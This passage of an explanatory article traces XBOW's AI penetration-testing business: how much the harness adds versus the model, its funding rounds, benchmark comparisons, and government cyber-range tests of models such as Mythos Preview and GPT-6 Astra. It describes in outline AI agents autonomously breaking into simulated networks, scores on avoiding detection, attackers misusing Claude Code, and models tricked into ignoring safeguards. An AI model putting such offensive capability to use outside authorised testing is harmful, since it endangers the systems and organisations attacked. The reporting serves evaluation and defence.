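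However, XBOW's experiment could not show how much the harness contributed, because both agents used the same one. Only the model changed, so the gain in the table is evidence of how much GPT-5 added. De Moor and Ziegler also explained the gain by differences between the models. DeepSeek's R1, an earlier reasoning model, had once thought for many minutes before sending a single request to a website, and then wrote an attack that got every address wrong. GPT-5 explored first and could write long, correct sequences of commands.

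To measure the harness's effect, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with and without it. Dhakal and colleagues call this problem the "attribution gap" and argue that researchers should test an ordinary coding agent with the same model before crediting a specialised system for its results.

XBOW had a strong commercial interest in the answer because it sells the harness. The more a model needs XBOW's platform to hack well, the harder it is for competitors to catch up just by using the same model. OpenAI also had an interest, since a "high" rating in a risk area triggers additional safeguards under its policy.

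### XBOW's reply to the International AI Safety Report

XBOW continued the argument on 2 March 2026 with *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), a response to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ziegler praised the report but said it had concluded that fully autonomous attacks "aren't possible yet".

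The experts' wording was more careful. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* quotes them as writing that "fully autonomous end-to-end attacks, however, have not been reported", which leaves open whether such attacks were possible. They meant attacks that run from the first break-in, through other machines on the network, to the theft of data. Ziegler acknowledged this and conceded that XBOW works only within the agreed limits of a penetration test, so XBOW had no counterexample.

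Ziegler's real disagreement was with the experts' explanation, which he quoted, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, the experts found that models issue irrelevant commands, lose track of what they have done and fail to recover from simple errors without human help. Ziegler replied with two examples. In one, XBOW used a chain of 48 steps to turn a minor flaw into a way to read a server's files. In the other, a benchmark exercise, it broke a website's badly implemented encryption in 17.5 minutes.

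These impressive attacks show that an AI system could complete long sequences, but not that it could do so reliably, because Ziegler didn't report how often similar attempts failed. His description of the system suggests that many did. XBOW runs thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow goal, so that when one gets stuck another can start afresh. He estimated that each task would take a person about 30 minutes, the same length as the software tasks that the experts thought AI agents could complete. XBOW may have found a way to carry out long attacks using agents that are reliable only on short tasks.

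That works well when failed attempts have few consequences, as in an authorised test. An intruder in a defended network has fewer chances, since each failed attempt may alert someone. The best-known real case at the time is consistent with this. As Briefly recounts, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese spies had used its general-purpose coding tool, Claude Code, to automate most of their attacks on about 30 companies and government bodies. People stepped in at the critical decisions, and only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

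Ziegler wrote that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the work, and concluded that continuous, automated penetration testing was "the only way to match the pace". Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, was just as worried about attackers who use AI, but in a statement quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, he urged organisations to invest in faster detection and robust controls as well as defensive AI.

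## New funding and stronger general models, 2026

On 18 March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced a $120 million Series C, slightly more than all its earlier rounds combined, that valued the company at over $1 billion. DFJ Growth and Northzone led the round. Sofina and Alkeon Capital joined as new investors, and Sequoia, Altimeter and Nat Friedman's NFDG Ventures invested again. XBOW planned to spend the money on selling to large companies, developing the product and expanding abroad. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation* put total funding at $237 million, which matches de Moor's earlier figure of $117 million plus the new round.

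De Moor still pointed to HackerOne as proof that the technology worked. Among his new investors, Barry Schuler of DFJ Growth said that XBOW had "also proved market demand", and Sanjot Malhi of Northzone said that Fortune 500 companies already relied on it, but neither gave a sales figure.

On 6 May, XBOW (2026) announced another $35 million as an extension of the same round. The money came from the investment arms of Accenture, Liberty Global, Nvidia, Samsung and the security company SentinelOne, which all have a business interest in the product, and from the venture firm DNX. XBOW said it had more than 100 customers, including the vaccine maker Moderna and the Czech internet company Seznam. It also had more than 250 employees, up from thirteen in mid-2024. The extension brought XBOW's total funding to $272 million, consistent with the "more than $270 million" in SecurityWeek's *Autonomous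 Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*.

Several of the new investors were also customers, and Samsung was also reselling XBOW in South Korea. A customer that invests has used the product and probably knows more about it than a venture firm. It also profits if XBOW grows, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company with no stake in XBOW. XBOW didn't say exactly how many of its 100 customers were investors, what they paid or how many had renewed.

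XBOW's competitors were also raising money. Horizon3, whose product attacks its customers' systems to show what a criminal could reach, raised $250 million in a Series E that tripled its valuation to $2 billion. RunSybil, another start-up selling AI penetration tests, raised $40 million. Horizon3 had not topped HackerOne's US ranking, so investors evidently didn't need that kind of proof to fund AI penetration testing.

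The companies that supply XBOW's models may be a bigger threat than either rival. If a general-purpose model can hack well with only simple software around it, customers might buy the model instead of XBOW's product.

### Plain coding agents on the XBOW benchmark

Dhakal and colleagues tested this possibility in July 2026. They ran three ordinary coding agents, with no software designed for hacking, twice each through the 104 exercises of the XBOW benchmark. They placed a new flag in each exercise for every run so that memorized flags would not work. All three agents used GPT-5. OpenAI's Codex did best, solving 70 exercises each time, while the other two solved between 46 and 58. Codex performed worse when given special instructions about security work.

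They then kept Codex as it was and changed only the model and the spending limit.

| Model in Codex | Average score | Solved in at least one of two runs | Average cost per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 of 104 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 of 104 | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 of 104 | $0.67 |

A coding assistant using GPT-5.5 solved 96 exercises on each run. XBOW's specialised system and the best human tester had each solved 88 in 2024. The higher spending limit explains only part of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 exercises for no more than $0.75 each, which was GPT-5's limit.

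Dhakal and colleagues estimated what a specialised harness adds by taking the specialised system's published score and subtracting the score of a plain agent running the same model, or the closest available match. They called the difference the "architecture residual". MAPTA, a system in which several agents divide the work and check one another's findings, had scored 76.9% with GPT-5. Codex averaged 67.3% with the same model, so MAPTA's residual was 9.6 percentage points, or ten exercises. A second system, PentestGPT V2, had a residual of 5.2 points with GPT-5.2.

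The two residuals come from different harnesses, and the better model left less room for improvement, so they don't show that the harness matters less as models improve. MAPTA solved about 29% of the exercises that plain Codex missed, and PentestGPT V2 gained the equivalent of about 26%. With GPT-5.5, even a perfect harness could add only 7.7 points, so the benchmark has become too easy to show much about the value of a specialised product.

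Codex could also make up for a missing harness by trying again. Its two GPT-5 runs together solved 81 exercises, one more than MAPTA, but cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA. A harness that provides such savings is useful to a company running thousands of tests.

Dhakal and colleagues did not test XBOW's own product, and they took the scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 from other papers. The exercises had been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned from published solutions even though the flags were new. About 40 exercises needed repairs before they would run, so the set wasn't identical to the one other researchers had used.

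Costs would also be higher on a customer's software than on a benchmark. With GPT-5.5, a successful attempt cost $0.44 on average and a failed one $3.47, because an agent that finds nothing keeps searching. Many searches of a customer's software will find nothing, so failed attempts could make up most of the bill.

### XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Around the time of the Series C, Anthropic invited XBOW to test Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model available only to selected organisations. Ziegler (2026) published the results on 12 May in *Mythos for Offensive Security*.

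Ten XBOW specialists examined Mythos Preview. In the main test, XBOW's agents attacked versions of open-source web applications that were known to contain a flaw. An agent passed only if it produced a validated exploit within 80 actions, each a command or a short script. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model when the test began. When both models also had the source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer.

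Ziegler also compared models by their odds of discovery, meaning hits divided by misses. In April, Ziegler had reported in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's new model missed 10% of the flaws, which gives odds of 9 to 1. This measure makes differences between strong models easier to see, because cutting misses from 10% to 5% raises the success rate by only five points but more than doubles the odds.

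GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally on the main measure. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, reported that GPT-5.5 missed 44% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, compared with 42% fewer for Mythos Preview. These scores cannot be compared directly with XBOW's results from August 2025. GPT-5 solved 79% of the company's internal benchmarks at that time but missed 40% of the flaws in the 2026 figures, so XBOW must have made the test harder or run it differently.

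The finding most useful to XBOW was that agents did worse without access to the running site than without the source code, even though all the flaws in the test were visible in the code. Mythos Preview's performance fell less than other models' when it had only the code to read, but it still fell a great deal. Ziegler called safe, structured access to live sites "the XBOW value proposition".

The scoring partly explains this result. An agent needed a working exploit to pass, and exploits are hard to write without a way to test them. The scoring is reasonable because a customer would usually want that proof, but the result doesn't show that reading code is a poor way to find flaws. It also doesn't show that an agent needs XBOW to reach a live site, since the plain coding agents in Dhakal and colleagues' study attacked running applications too. XBOW's specialists used Mythos Preview both in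 Claude Code and inside XBOW's agents, but Ziegler gave no scores comparing the two, so the harness's contribution remained unmeasured, as it had with GPT-5.

The case for a harness is stronger on safety. XBOW asked models whether particular scripts would be safe to run against a customer's site, using borderline examples that its staff had labelled by hand. Mythos Preview answered 77.8% correctly and Opus 4.6 81.2%. Ziegler said that Mythos Preview tended to follow the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model, scored 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the instructions for it. Scores on such difficult examples don't mean that a fifth of Mythos Preview's commands would do damage. But they show that a model can become much better at finding flaws without becoming better at protecting the system it is testing, so a company that lets software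 attack its live website has good reason to want a separate check.

Mythos Preview was also expensive. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that a cheaper model could often do better for the same money by making more attempts. XBOW therefore uses several models and chooses between them according to the task. It added GPT-5.5 to its product in June, and Ford told customers that they would no longer have to keep up with each new release. This service is useful, but a competitor could offer it too.

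Ziegler described a model as "a brain without a body", and XBOW sells the harness that lets a model act. Some outside evidence supports his point. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Booz Allen, which also sells security services, concludes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk they pose. The test results suggest that a harness matters a great deal, but also that a good one may be cheap to build, which isn't entirely convenient for a company in XBOW's position.

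The models were also taking over some of the harness's work. The harness had been replacing agents that got stuck, but in XBOW's own examples, GPT-5.5 persisted too long only half as often as previous GPT models. It also logged in to target applications in about half as many steps as the next best model. As a result, XBOW's engineers had to keep finding new things for the harness to do well, such as safety checks and proof of findings.

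XBOW could still offer expertise. By late November, XBOW had reported that one of its researchers, working with AI agents, combined three flaws into an attack on Google's Chrome browser. Google paid $250,000, its first reward of the year for a complete attack of this kind. The attack is far more impressive than most of the flaws XBOW had reported on HackerOne, and it is evidence against critics who had seen only simple findings there. But it is weaker evidence of what XBOW's product can do for a customer on its own, because a skilled person led the work.

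### Who could use the strongest models

In the spring, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which could use it to look for flaws in their own software. On 23 April, Ziegler wrote that OpenAI was releasing a "rather comparable" model to everyone. XBOW had been testing Mythos Preview for weeks by then but could not yet publish the results.

Government testing also found little difference between the models. According to gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level hacking exercises and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, but ten attempts are too few to show which model is better.

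Restricting a model can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help, but the benefit shrinks quickly once another company sells an equally good model. The two models reached their different audiences within weeks of each other, leaving very little time to repair the software a large organisation depends on. Anthropic's decision may still have helped, because the selected organisations could start early and GPT-5.5 had its own restrictions on use.

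A supplier can sell a model openly and still decide what each user may do with it, as well as who may have it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, it said it had made the model harder to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The company could also make the model refuse more requests from users it had flagged as high-risk.

XBOW could benefit if its suppliers refuse most hacking requests from the public but allow them from security companies they trust, because its customers would then be paying partly for permission they could not easily get themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given XBOW early access, which suggests it is well placed. But XBOW would also depend on its suppliers to keep granting that permission, and they could decide to sell their own penetration tests.

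### The AI Security Institute's December test

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI published much stronger evidence of what general models could do in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

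AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The models began with access to the network but no login details, and they had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

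*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Moor had put the price of an ordinary penetration test at $18,000. That price also covers planning, supervision and a report, but the cost of the search itself had become very small.

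These results also bear on Ziegler's dispute with the *International AI Safety Report* over whether AI can carry out long attacks reliably. His reply lacked evidence like AISI's 23 successes in 23 completed runs. General-purpose models achieved these without XBOW's product, and AISI thought a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results further.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A mistake in the router's settings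 also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines outside.

The absence of human defenders may be the most important limitation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws in individual challenges. GPT-5 had scored 49% and 35% on these skills a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5's 51%. The challenges may have changed between the two tests, but Irregular also found no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against any fully hardened target.
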